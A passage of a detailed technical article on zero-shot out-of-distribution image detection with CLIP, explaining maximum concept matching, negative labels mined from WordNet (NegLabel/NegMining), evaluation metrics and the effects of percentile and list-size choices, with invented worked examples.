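# Mining negative labels from large lexicons for zero-shot image out-of-distribution detection

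## Background: rejecting unfamiliar images with an image-text model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. In image recognition, the user supplies these classes as a list of names. An image that shows one of them is in-distribution (ID), and an image that shows none of them is OOD and should be rejected. One family of methods detects OOD images without any training, using a pretrained image-text model and a large word list. These methods add thousands of other words to the class names and reject an image that resembles the added words more than the class names.

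### The forced choice

An ordinary image classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and outputs the most probable class. It therefore assigns every image to one of its classes, even an image that belongs to none of them. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) give the example of a tree classified as a bird because the classes did not include trees. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) says that such a classifier assumes a closed world, in which training and test images come from the same distribution.

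The forced choice does harm because the winning probability is often high even for an unfamiliar image. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that produces the probabilities. It uses the exponential, so a small lead in the input becomes a large lead in the output. They worried that a medical diagnosis model that fails in this way would not flag the cases a doctor should look at.

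The same experiments produced the field's first baseline. The highest softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it tends to be lower for OOD images than for correctly classified ones. A detector can therefore rank images by this probability and reject those with the lowest values.

Detectors of this older kind need a classifier trained on labeled ID images. Zero-shot detection needs no ID training images, only the ID class names and a pretrained model. Ming and colleagues point out that the list of names determines what counts as OOD, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. If the user lists only birds, a photograph of a tree is OOD even if the model was pretrained on a million photographs of trees. The same photograph becomes ID if the user adds "tree" to the list.

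### CLIP and its similarity scores

Most of this work uses the pretrained model CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and strings of words into vectors of the same length (512 numbers in the base-size model). Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of an image and its own caption point in similar directions, while those of an image and a caption from another pair do not.

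The measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity. For an image vector *h* and a text vector *e* it is

$$\cos(h, e) = \frac{h \cdot e}{\lVert h\rVert \, \lVert e\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

To classify an image with CLIP, the user puts each class name into a template, usually "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the image, and the predicted class is the one whose prompt vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because a new task requires only new class names. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on 1.28 million labeled examples.

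The template is used because web captions are rarely a single word. Radford and colleagues found that it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label. It does not resolve ambiguous words, however. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the bird, but the text encoder receives the word "crane" for both. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in one pet dataset, but the word alone could also mean an athlete. Any method that feeds CLIP thousands of isolated words has this problem.

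Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but CLIP's image-text similarities occupy a small part of that range. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), who used CLIP to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*, never observed a negative value and generally found values between roughly zero and 0.4. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes an open dataset of web images and captions that excludes every pair with a similarity below 0.3, a cut-off chosen by looking at examples. These observations fit the rule of thumb, repeated by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, that similarity is about 0.3 for a matching pair and about 0.1 for a mismatched one. So the difference between a right and a wrong description is around 0.2, and between two plausible descriptions it may be a few hundredths.

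Differences that small nearly vanish in a plain softmax. The usual cure is a temperature τ, a positive number that divides every similarity before the exponential:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A small τ stretches the gaps. Suppose a photograph of a husky has the following invented similarities to three labels.

| Label | Similarity | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.1 | Probability, τ = 0.01 |
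|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky | 0.30 | 35.7% | 51.2% | 88.1% |
| malamute | 0.28 | 35.0% | 41.9% | 11.9% |
| teapot | 0.10 | 29.3% | 6.9% | below 0.001% |

At τ = 1 the teapot is almost as probable as the dog. At τ = 0.01 the teapot's probability is negligible, and the dog's 0.02 lead in similarity over the malamute makes it more than seven times as probable. The labels have the same order in every column, but the gaps between their probabilities change. CLIP learns the temperature during training, starting from 0.07, with a lower limit of 0.01. Jiang and colleagues use 0.01 for their detector.

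### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues carried the old baseline over to CLIP under the name maximum concept matching (MCM). With K class names and similarities s₁ to s_K, the score of an image x is the highest softmax probability over the names:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

The detector accepts the image as ID if the score reaches a threshold λ and rejects it otherwise. Ming and colleagues set λ so that a large share of ID images, typically 95%, passes. Choosing λ this way requires a sample of ID images, although computing the score does not.

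Their default temperature is 1, which looks odd after the table above. With 100 classes an even split gives each name 0.010, and the threshold in one of their tests was about 0.011. But a detector only has to rank images, and for that the tiny differences are enough. When τ is large compared with the gaps, the score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar{s}}{\tau}\right),$$

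where s̄ is the average similarity over all the names. MCM at temperature 1 thus measures how far the best name stands above the average name. Ming and colleagues observed that this gap is larger for ID images, while an OOD image tends to have much the same similarity to every name.

MCM has this weakness because it only compares an image's similarities to the ID names with one another. With the same three labels, a photograph of a dog that could be either breed might have similarities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10, while a photograph of something unrelated that matches no label well might have 0.20, 0.20 and 0.00. Lowering every similarity by 0.10 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the ID photograph and the unrelated one receive exactly the same score at any temperature.

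*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) reports that the problem in the three-label example also occurs in conventional classifiers with many classes. These classifiers spread probability among visually similar classes, so a familiar image can have a low maximum probability.

The opposite error occurs when an OOD image lies close to a single known class. If "wolf" is not on the list, an image of a wolf might have similarities of 0.27 to husky, 0.22 to malamute and 0.08 to teapot. At τ = 0.01 its score is 99.3%, against 50% for the ambiguous dog, and at τ = 1 the wolf still scores higher. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur et al., 2026), a study of medical images, still uses MCM as its example of a typical confidence score and notes that such scores can overlook unknown concepts that closely resemble the known ones.

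Ming and colleagues saw using only ID names as an advantage, because in many applications nobody can say beforehand what the unknowns will be. Jiang and colleagues thought this restriction underused CLIP's text encoder, so their method, NegLabel, also uses words that aren't ID names.

### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every comparison of detectors reports AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

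To see how they relate, suppose there are 20 ID images and 10 OOD images, with no tied scores. Six OOD images score below all the ID images, and the other four score above 1, 2, 4 and 8 ID images respectively.

- For AUROC, there are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image wins 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 of them, so the ID image wins 185, and AUROC is 92.5%.
- For FPR95, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 ID images, so it sits at the second-lowest ID score. Three OOD images lie above it, and FPR95 is 30%.

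A detector with an AUROC above 90% can therefore still accept nearly a third of OOD images. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while FPR95 measures errors at one demanding threshold and can change substantially because of a few low-scoring ID images. Neither metric reflects how common OOD images are in practice, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel raise about AUROC when the two groups differ greatly in size.

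### The standard ImageNet-1k test

The usual test comes from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). Earlier work had mostly used small images and few classes. Huang and Li showed that this could be misleading, since the maximum-softmax baseline's FPR95 rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as the number of ImageNet classes grew from 50 to 1,000. Their test uses all 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes as ID and draws OOD images from four other collections. The table describes each collection and gives Ming and colleagues' results for MCM on the base-size CLIP model (ViT-B/16).

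| OOD set | Contents | Images | MCM AUROC | MCM FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 classes of plants | 10,000 | 94.61% | 30.91% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene categories, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | 92.57% | 37.59% |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | 89.77% | 44.69% |
| Textures | surface patterns, the whole dataset | 5,640 | 86.11% | 57.77% |
| Average | | | 90.77% | 42.74% |

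The average weights each collection equally, so Textures counts as much as the others even though it has little more than half as many images. Jiang and colleagues reran MCM on the same model and got an average FPR95 of 43.93%. A difference of about one percentage point between two papers should not carry much weight.

The benchmark also shows that the softmax improves detection. When Ming and colleagues used the highest raw similarity as the score, the average FPR95 was 69.08%, about 26 points worse than with MCM. The raw maximum would have separated the ambiguous dog from the unrelated photograph in the example above (0.30 against 0.20), but over thousands of images, a score that also takes the other names into account works much better. They also proved that if an OOD image's similarities to the names are uniform enough, MCM with any temperature above a certain bound accepts no more OOD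 images than the raw maximum does. For 100 ImageNet classes against iNaturalist, they estimated the bound at about 0.65, which is below their default temperature of 1.

How often MCM wrongly accepts an image depends heavily on the list of class names. It accepted only 0.08% of images from the same four collections when the ID classes were car models, but 32.58% when they were 100 ImageNet classes. When the list is long and varied, more images resemble something on it.

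Huang and Li picked the iNaturalist, SUN and Places categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, then sampled images from them at random, so some images may still contain ImageNet objects. The test is still the common benchmark. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports results on the same four collections with the same two measures.

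### WordNet

The outside words usually come from WordNet, an English lexical database from Princeton University. Miller (1995) describes its basic unit as the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning, such as "pipe" and "tube". A word with several meanings appears in several synsets. For example, the noun "leaf" has one for the part of a plant, one for the sheet of paper and one for the hinged section of a table. In 1995, WordNet held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses, and about 17% of its words had more than one meaning.

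WordNet covers nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It arranges nouns in a hierarchy from specific to general, so a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant. It organizes adjectives mainly by opposition, with pairs such as wet and dry. NegLabel uses the nouns and adjectives.

Each ImageNet class corresponds to a WordNet synset. Radford and colleagues also included WordNet's synsets among the 500,000 search queries used to gather CLIP's training pairs, so CLIP is more likely, though not certain, to have been trained on a given WordNet word paired with a fitting image. The link to ImageNet creates a problem, because WordNet also contains synonyms of the class names, broader terms and often narrower ones, and many of these words describe an ID image just as well as its own class name does.

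## What makes a word a negative label

A negative label is a word that a detector adds to the ID class names. The detector treats an image's resemblance to this word as evidence that the image is not ID. Only some words are suitable, and the literature describes them in three ways.

- **Semantic:** the word is true of no ID class. "Cactus" is negative for a list of dog breeds because no dog is a cactus.
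- **Geometric:** the word's text vector lies far from the text vectors of the ID class names.
- **Functional:** OOD images resemble the word more than ID images do, as measured by the similarity between image vectors and the word's vector.

Detection needs only the functional property, because a detector compares images with words, not words with each other. Papers nevertheless use the three definitions interchangeably. Jiang and colleagues first describe negative labels functionally, as words outside the ID list that have lower affinity with ID images than with OOD images. They then look for words far from the ID names and treat that distance as a measure of difference in meaning. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, still describes good ones as having "sufficient semantic differences from the ID labels".

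The substitution is practical because checking the functional property requires both ID and OOD images, and in the zero-shot setting the user has neither. Jiang and colleagues concede that it would seem better to choose words far from the ID images themselves. They use the ID names instead because CLIP's training pulls matching images and texts together. Their selection rule, NegMining, therefore keeps the words farthest from the ID names.

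Distance from the ID labels is only half of the requirement. A word far from "husky" probably won't match photographs of huskies, but it also has to match some other photograph. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) make a related criticism in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*. They argue that Jiang and colleagues assume negative labels fit OOD images better than ID images, when this gap comes from choosing the farthest words first. The gap shrinks as the detector uses more of the lexicon, and in their model it disappears once every word is in use.

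### Four words put to the test

Suppose the ID classes are husky, tabby cat and sports car, and the OOD images show plants, landscapes, furniture and occasionally other animals. The table gives invented figures for how often ID and OOD images match each of four candidate words. An image matches a word when their similarity exceeds some threshold.

| Word | True of no ID class | Far from the ID names | ID images that match | OOD images that match | Works as a negative label |
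|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| malamute | yes | no | 25% | 1% | no |
| theology | yes | yes | 0% | 0% | no |
| sled | yes | fairly | 4% | 1% | no |
| cactus | yes | yes | 0% | 3% | yes |

All four words pass the semantic test, so it does nothing here to separate the useful word from the others.

Malamutes and huskies are different breeds that look alike. If "malamute" is a negative label, it receives 11.9% of the total probability for the husky photograph in the earlier temperature example, at a temperature of 0.01. Jiang and colleagues use the same two breeds as their example of classes that CLIP confuses. The confusion does their method little harm on ImageNet, because both breeds are ID classes and the score adds up the probabilities of all ID names. It becomes harmful when the user lists only one of the breeds as an ID class.

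"Theology" is far from all three ID names, but it is also far from everything else that can be photographed. Chen and colleagues give "idealism" and "metaphysics" as examples of words that images almost never match, because the model cannot connect such abstract words with visible content. Jiang and colleagues found that using the 100 WordNet words farthest from the ImageNet names gave an average AUROC of 53.16%, barely above chance, while 100 words picked at random gave 90.27%. They explain that the top-ranked words are far from both ID and OOD images. The problem is limited to the extreme end of the ranking, since the 200 farthest words gave 89.61%, and with 10,000 words, choosing by distance gave 94.21%, compared with 92.01% for choosing at random.

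Sleds and huskies are quite different things, but "sled" fails as a negative label because huskies pull sleds. CLIP turns the whole picture into a single vector, so a photograph of a husky in harness can resemble both words. Neither a dictionary nor a comparison of text vectors reliably shows this.

"Cactus" passes all three tests, but it passes the functional one only because the OOD images include some desert plants. Chen and colleagues similarly note that astronomical terms stay unmatched when the test images show everyday items. A word's usefulness as a negative label therefore depends on the test images as well as the ID classes. If the OOD images were mostly malamutes, "cactus" would be useless and "malamute" would be the best of the four. For a malamute photograph with similarities of 0.30 to "malamute" and 0.28 to "husky", the negative label would receive 88.1% of the probability.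 Without that label, the detector would probably accept the photograph as a husky.

A word can work as a negative label even when it is true of an ID class. Every sports car is a vehicle, but if all the OOD images showed buses and trucks, they would match "vehicle" far more often than a mixture of huskies, cats and sports cars would.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence on the OOD images. They collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that human annotators, on close inspection, placed outside the 1,000 classes. More than half show a close sibling of the originally labelled class, such as a different breed or a related species. They compared two sets of negative labels on eight image-text models, using the same scoring rule. One set held the 5,000 WordNet words farthest from the ID names. The other held about 19,600 close siblings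 of the ID classes, which a language model had generated at 20 per class. The table shows the mean FPR95.

| OOD images | Far WordNet words | Close siblings of the ID classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% |

Sibling labels do better when the outliers are closely related to the known classes and much worse when the outliers are plants or scenes.

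### From known outliers to a lexicon

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) introduced the idea of adding words for the outliers. Earlier detectors used "outlier exposure", which means training on example images of outliers. Fort and colleagues proposed a weaker form for users who have no such images but know what the outliers are called. They gave CLIP the ID class names and the OOD class names, applied a single softmax over both lists, and used the total probability of the ID names as the score.

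They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images with 10 and 100 classes, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed digits. The table gives AUROC.

| ID images | OOD images | Words added | ID names only | With added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 class names | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 class names | 89.17% | 94.68% |
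| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

The figure 94.68% appears twice because exchanging the roles of the two collections replaces each score with one minus that score and leaves AUROC the same. For comparison, the researchers sorted CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images by hand and reached about 96%.

A negative label does not have to be the exact name of the outlier. For the images of digits, the general word "number" was enough.

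Outside a benchmark, however, users seldom know what the outliers will be. In *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP*, Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues (2021) called it impractical to assume that they do, and used a model to generate the words instead. Their method, ZOC, attaches a text generator, trained on captioned photographs, to CLIP's image encoder. The generator writes a description of each test image, and ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words at every position in it. ZOC adds these words to the ID names, applies a softmax over the whole list, and treats the total probability of the generated words as evidence that the image is OOD.

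In one ZOC example, the ID names are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog, and the image shows a boat. The generator did not produce the word "boat", but ZOC still rejected the image because other generated words fit it better than the ID names did. Over five small benchmarks, ZOC averaged 91.0% AUROC, compared with 87.3% for CLIP's maximum softmax probability over the ID names.

ZOC's weakness is that it also describes ID images. It generates words to fit whatever the image shows, so a good description of a known object includes words that compete with the object's class name. Esmaeilpour and colleagues report such an error with an image of an espresso, an ID class. The generator produced "coffee", and the image received a high OOD score. By the functional definition, "coffee" is a poor negative label here because it fits the ID image about as well as an OOD one.

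Jiang and colleagues expected this problem to grow with the number of classes and rebuilt ZOC for ImageNet-1k. They used a newer model to describe the images and ChatGPT to remove words too similar to the class names. The rebuilt system's average FPR95 was 85.19%, about twice that of MCM. This result is weak evidence about the original system because competitors rebuilt it with different components, but the cause they suggest also appears in the espresso example.

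Their method, NegLabel, still combines the ID names with other words, but it takes these words, 10,000 in total, from WordNet before testing and uses the same list for every image. It therefore needs no caption generator, and an image of a known object no longer adds a description that competes with the object's ID name. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) similarly uses a large auxiliary set of outlier class names as prompts for CLIP.

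A fixed list may not contain a word for a given outlier. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* that such lists sample the space outside the ID classes too sparsely. Their method uses incoming test images to guide the choice of words, which restores some of ZOC's dependence on the image and brings the choice closer to the functional definition.

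### What the true names would achieve

Jiang and colleagues ran Fort and colleagues' method on the standard ImageNet-1k test with the true class names of all the OOD images as negative labels, which shows how well a detector could do if it had the right words. They call this setup an oracle, since no real user would have that list.

| OOD set | NegLabel FPR95 | Oracle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.47% |
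| SUN | 20.53% | 7.11% |
| Places | 35.59% | 25.32% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 24.88% |
| Average | 25.40% | 14.69% |

The oracle, which uses the outliers' true names as negative labels, had an average AUROC of 96.88%, compared with 94.21% for NegLabel, which chooses its labels without knowledge of the outliers. NegLabel does almost as well as the oracle on the iNaturalist plants, but on Textures, using the true names would remove more than 40% of the remaining errors.

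These results depend on a temperature of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, which Jiang and colleagues say was Fort and colleagues' original setting, the oracle's average FPR95 rose to 64.20%, worse than MCM. The score then mostly reflects the average similarity over each list, so one excellent match among hundreds of names hardly changes it.

The oracle is a useful upper reference, but a method can outperform it. Chen and colleagues used only negative labels made from invented phrases, such as "white creature", and reached an FPR95 of 18.74% on Textures, below the oracle's 24.88%. They also used different prompt templates, which may account for part of the difference. Another possible reason is that a texture's official name may not be the phrase CLIP associates most strongly with its image.

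The oracle's lead is much larger for outliers close to the known classes. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used the 522 true labels of their images as negative labels, mean FPR95 over the eight models was 13.8%, compared with 58.6% for the siblings from the language model. They conclude that current models can tell these images apart and that the missing vocabulary is what limits detection. This is less true of the base-size CLIP model used in most papers, which accepted 33.6% of the outliers even with the correct labels, compared with 6.0% for the best model.

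### The fairness objection

WordNet contains names for a huge number of ordinary things, probably including many of the outliers in the benchmark. If so, NegLabel may be using the names of some of the outliers it is tested on, as Fort and colleagues did openly.

Jiang and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that the comparison is fair as long as the word list is large enough. They compare the situation to that of CLIP, which researchers accept as a zero-shot classifier even though its pretraining data may have included material relevant to the test. They add that developers who know some likely outliers can add those names to the list by hand.

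Later definitions of the task support them. *NegRefine* (2025) rules out using training data to tune the model or its prompts. Chen and colleagues say that the pretraining data may overlap with the test images, and that the setting only rules out fine-tuning on ID images. Both definitions allow the use of a general dictionary.

The reply correctly distinguishes NegLabel from the oracle. Fort and colleagues' list contains the outliers' names because someone knew what the outliers were. NegMining selects words using only the ID names, so it would choose the same words whatever the test images showed. Exact names also matter less than the objection implies. Jiang and colleagues show OOD images whose best-matching negative label is plainly wrong, and the detector can still reject them because the wrong label fits better than any ID name.

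A method can follow the benchmark's rules and still perform worse elsewhere. The benchmark's outliers are plants, scenes and textures, and a general English dictionary has plenty of words for these. It may lack words for an unfamiliar factory defect or a rare clinical finding, so an average FPR95 of 25.40% is little guide to how well the method would reject such images. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the same method accepted about three quarters of the outliers when its far WordNet words did not describe them well.

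Jiang and colleagues' reply also relies only on the analogy with pretraining, without a matching test of the dictionary. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that CLIP's developers removed the data that overlapped with their test tasks and found an insignificant drop in average performance. The equivalent experiment for NegLabel would delete the benchmark outliers' names and their synonyms from WordNet, choose the negative labels again and measure how far the results fall. Jiang and colleagues' suggestion of adding known outliers by hand is sensible for a working system, but a benchmark result obtained that way should be grouped with the oracle's.

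## How the words are chosen: distance, percentile and cut-off

NegMining, NegLabel's selection rule, keeps the lexicon words farthest from the ID names. It needs a way to measure a word's distance from a whole list of names, which may have 1,000 entries, and a cut-off for how many words to keep.

### The steps of NegMining

Jiang and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps.

1. The text encoder turns every ID class name and every candidate word into a vector, with the same prompt for all of them. The candidates are WordNet's nouns and adjectives, roughly 70,000 to 80,000 words. (Rozumnyi and colleagues count 79,403 in their version.)
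2. For each candidate, the procedure computes the cosine similarity to each ID name and puts a minus sign in front. The results are negative numbers, and a larger one means a greater distance: −0.4 is farther than −0.8.
3. It reduces these distances to a single number, the 5th percentile, which is the value that 5% of them fall below.
4. It sorts the candidates by this number and keeps the 10,000 with the largest values.

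For candidate *i* with text vector ẽᵢ, and K class names with text vectors e₁ to e_K, the distance is

$$d_i = \operatorname{percentile}_{\eta}\left(\{-\cos(\tilde e_i, e_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}\right).$$

By default, η is 0.05. At η = 0, the formula gives the distance to the nearest ID name. M is the number of words kept. The whole process takes a few minutes on one graphics card. The code released by Jiang and colleagues computes the list from the user's ID names and does not include a ready-made one.

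Suppose there are five ID classes and five candidates, with the made-up similarities below. The 5th percentile of five numbers is nearly the minimum, so this example uses the 25th, which is the second-smallest distance.

| Candidate | husky | beagle | tabby cat | sports car | teapot | Minimum distance | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
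| malamute | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.92 | −0.78 |
| kettle | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.57 |
| cactus | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.62 | −0.62 | −0.61 |
| theology | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.46 |

With M = 2, the minimum distance selects "theology" and "cactus". The 25th percentile selects "theology" and "kettle", even though "kettle" is very close to "teapot", because the percentile ignores each candidate's nearest class and "kettle" has only one near class. "Malamute" is not selected because it is close to two classes.

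### What the percentile ignores

With 1,000 ID classes, using the 5th percentile distance excludes roughly the 50 nearest classes. A word can therefore be a synonym of one class name, or closely related to 40 of them, and still count as far from the list. The number of excluded classes grows with the list, from at most one for ten classes to about five for 100.

Isolated classes are therefore the most likely to have a similar word chosen as a negative label. ImageNet-1k has more than 100 dog breeds, so the name of a missing breed is probably close to more than 50 classes and ranks as near. Triceratops is the only dinosaur class. The name of another dinosaur may be close to that class and few others, in which case the percentile would not reflect the similarity.

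Jiang and colleagues chose a percentile rather than the minimum distance to protect the ranking from outliers among the ID names. If one class name has an odd vector that lies close to many candidates, the minimum distance makes them all look near, and the rule discards useful words because of that one name. They also argue against a high percentile, because the ID names nearest a candidate are the most likely to share its meaning.

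The paper's appendix makes the stronger claim that the strategy guarantees a "substantial margin" between a negative label and every ID label. Using the minimum distance does give some margin. If the last word on the list has a distance of −0.6, no selected word has a similarity above 0.6 to any class. But the size of the margin depends on M, because the rule fixes the number of words and not the distance.

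Using the 5th percentile does not guarantee that a chosen word is far from every class name. A candidate with a similarity of 1.0 to one class name and 0.4 to the other 999 has a 5th-percentile distance of −0.4, the same as a candidate with a similarity of 0.4 to all 1,000. The rule guarantees a margin from only about 95% of the classes, and the exceptions can differ from word to word. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many of their 10,000 words are close to a class name.

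A separate problem is that the detailed pseudocode in the same appendix sorts the distances from largest to smallest before it picks an element near the start. Read literally, it measures the distance to one of the farthest classes. The formula in the main text, unlike the pseudocode, matches the paper's explanation and results.

They tested 24 percentiles on the standard ImageNet-1k benchmark, including these.

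| Percentile | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (minimum distance) | 93.97% | 26.81% |
| 1st | 94.13% | 26.03% |
| 5th | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| 25th | 94.19% | 25.52% |
| 50th | 94.15% | 25.63% |
| 75th | 94.01% | 26.04% |
| 95th | 93.50% | 28.08% |

The 5th percentile performs best, but only slightly. Average AUROC stays between 94.15% and 94.21% from the 2nd percentile to the 50th, even though the 50th leaves out the nearer half of all classes. A word's distances to its 50th-nearest and 500th-nearest classes are probably correlated, so the 5th and 50th percentiles select much the same words. Using the minimum distance raises average FPR95 by 1.4 points. More than 60% of that increase comes from Textures, where FPR95 rises from 43.56% to 47.09%.

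Jiang and colleagues picked the 5th percentile using the same four OOD collections on which they report their main result. This would normally be a concern, but the results vary so little across percentiles that the choice can hardly have inflated the method's scores. The ablation also gives little reason to allow negative labels that are close to an isolated class, since using the minimum distance excludes them and worsens the results only slightly.

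### How many words to keep

The number of words matters more than the percentile. Jiang and colleagues compared words chosen by NegMining with words drawn at random from WordNet, averaging ten random draws for each number of words.

| Words | Mined, AUROC | Random, AUROC | Mined, FPR95 | Random, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.16% | 90.27% | 99.24% | 45.00% |
| 200 | 89.61% | 90.80% | 46.20% | 40.97% |
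| 1,000 | 91.60% | 91.67% | 36.14% | 35.69% |
| 2,000 | 93.01% | 91.84% | 30.42% | 34.99% |
| 5,000 | 93.93% | 92.01% | 26.63% | 34.67% |
| 10,000 | 94.21% | 92.01% | 25.40% | 34.69% |
| 20,000 | 93.85% | 92.09% | 26.56% | 34.23% |
| 50,000 | 92.70% | 92.16% | 31.67% | 34.03% |

With random selection, going from 1,000 to 50,000 words adds only half a point of AUROC. Mining does worse than random selection at first, matches it at about 1,000 words, peaks at 10,000 and then declines as the list includes words closer to the ID names. The two methods must eventually give the same result, because a list that contains the whole lexicon is the same however the words are ranked.

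About half of NegLabel's advantage over MCM does not require careful word selection. In the same paper, MCM's average FPR95 is 43.93%, while NegLabel's is 34.69% with 10,000 random words and 25.40% with 10,000 mined words. NegLabel also uses a different prompt and temperature from MCM, so not all of the improvement with random words comes from the words.

The best number of words differs between OOD collections. For the iNaturalist plants it is 2,000, which gives an FPR95 of 1.17%, compared with 6.89% at 50,000 words. For SUN, Places and Textures it is 10,000. Botanical names may explain the difference. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* lists "genus lepidobotrys" and "dwarf golden chinkapin" among the words selected by text distance, and ImageNet-1k has few plant classes. If such names cluster at the far end of the ranking, a short list covers plants but has few words that match a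 street or a woven surface.

The best number of words also changes with the model and the test data. In *ClusterMine*, Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues (2025) ran NegLabel on a much larger CLIP model, ViT-H, with six OOD collections chosen for low overlap with ImageNet. Increasing the list from 10,000 to 40,000 words raised the average AUROC from 89.30% to 92.27% and lowered the average FPR95 from 42.19% to 35.31%. The shorter list again worked better on the plants (an FPR95 of 2.46% against 6.75%), but the longer one worked better on the other five collections. Adaloglou and colleagues conclude that the cut-off is hard to determine in advance. A user without OOD images has no direct way to tune it, and the default of 10,000 comes from one benchmark.

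### Why the farthest 100 words fail

Jiang and colleagues attribute the near-chance result for 100 mined words to those words being far from both ID and OOD images. They also found that 100 words can be enough if they are drawn at random from the mined 10,000. These gave an average AUROC of 92.20%, compared with 90.27% for 100 words from the whole lexicon and 91.60% for the 1,000 farthest words. NegMining is therefore useful mainly for removing words close to the ID names. Its ranking of the remaining words is a poor guide to which are best.

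The scoring procedure may add to the collapse. NegLabel divides its words into 100 groups by default, scores the image against each group and averages the scores, so with 100 words each group contains a single word. This cannot be the whole explanation, because 100 random words still gave 90.27%, apparently with the same grouping. The random selections appear to have used groups because their result for 10,000 words is identical to the one reported elsewhere in the paper for random words with groups.

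However, rounding could make single-word groups harmful when every word is extremely far away. Suppose an ID image has a similarity of 0.30 to its class name, an OOD image has a similarity of 0.24 to its best ID name, and all 100 negative labels have a similarity of 0.05 to both images. At a temperature of 0.01, and ignoring the other ID names, one negative label receives a share of about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ for the ID image and $5.6 \times 10^{-9}$ for the OOD image. The score is 1 minus this share. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so both scores round to exactly 1. The images then tie in every group, and averaging cannot separate them. If all 100 words were in one group, their combined share for the OOD image would be about $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$, which is large enough to change the stored score.

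With exact arithmetic, grouping would make almost no difference here, because the average of 100 tiny shares is simply their total divided by 100.

The published figures are compatible with widespread ties. With 100 words, AUROC lies between 53.04% and 53.34% on all four OOD collections, and FPR95 is above 99% on each, although plants, scenes and textures give very different results at every other list size. With 200 words, AUROC on the plants rises from 53.18% to 99.23%. Jiang and colleagues do not examine the possibility of ties. Repeating the test with a single group, or with higher numerical precision, would show how much of the poor result at 100 words comes from the words themselves.

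### Distances between texts and distances to images

NegMining measures distances between texts, but the detector compares texts with images. Using text distances to choose the words therefore relies on the assumption that if "husky" lies close to photographs of huskies, a word far from "husky" is also far from those photographs.

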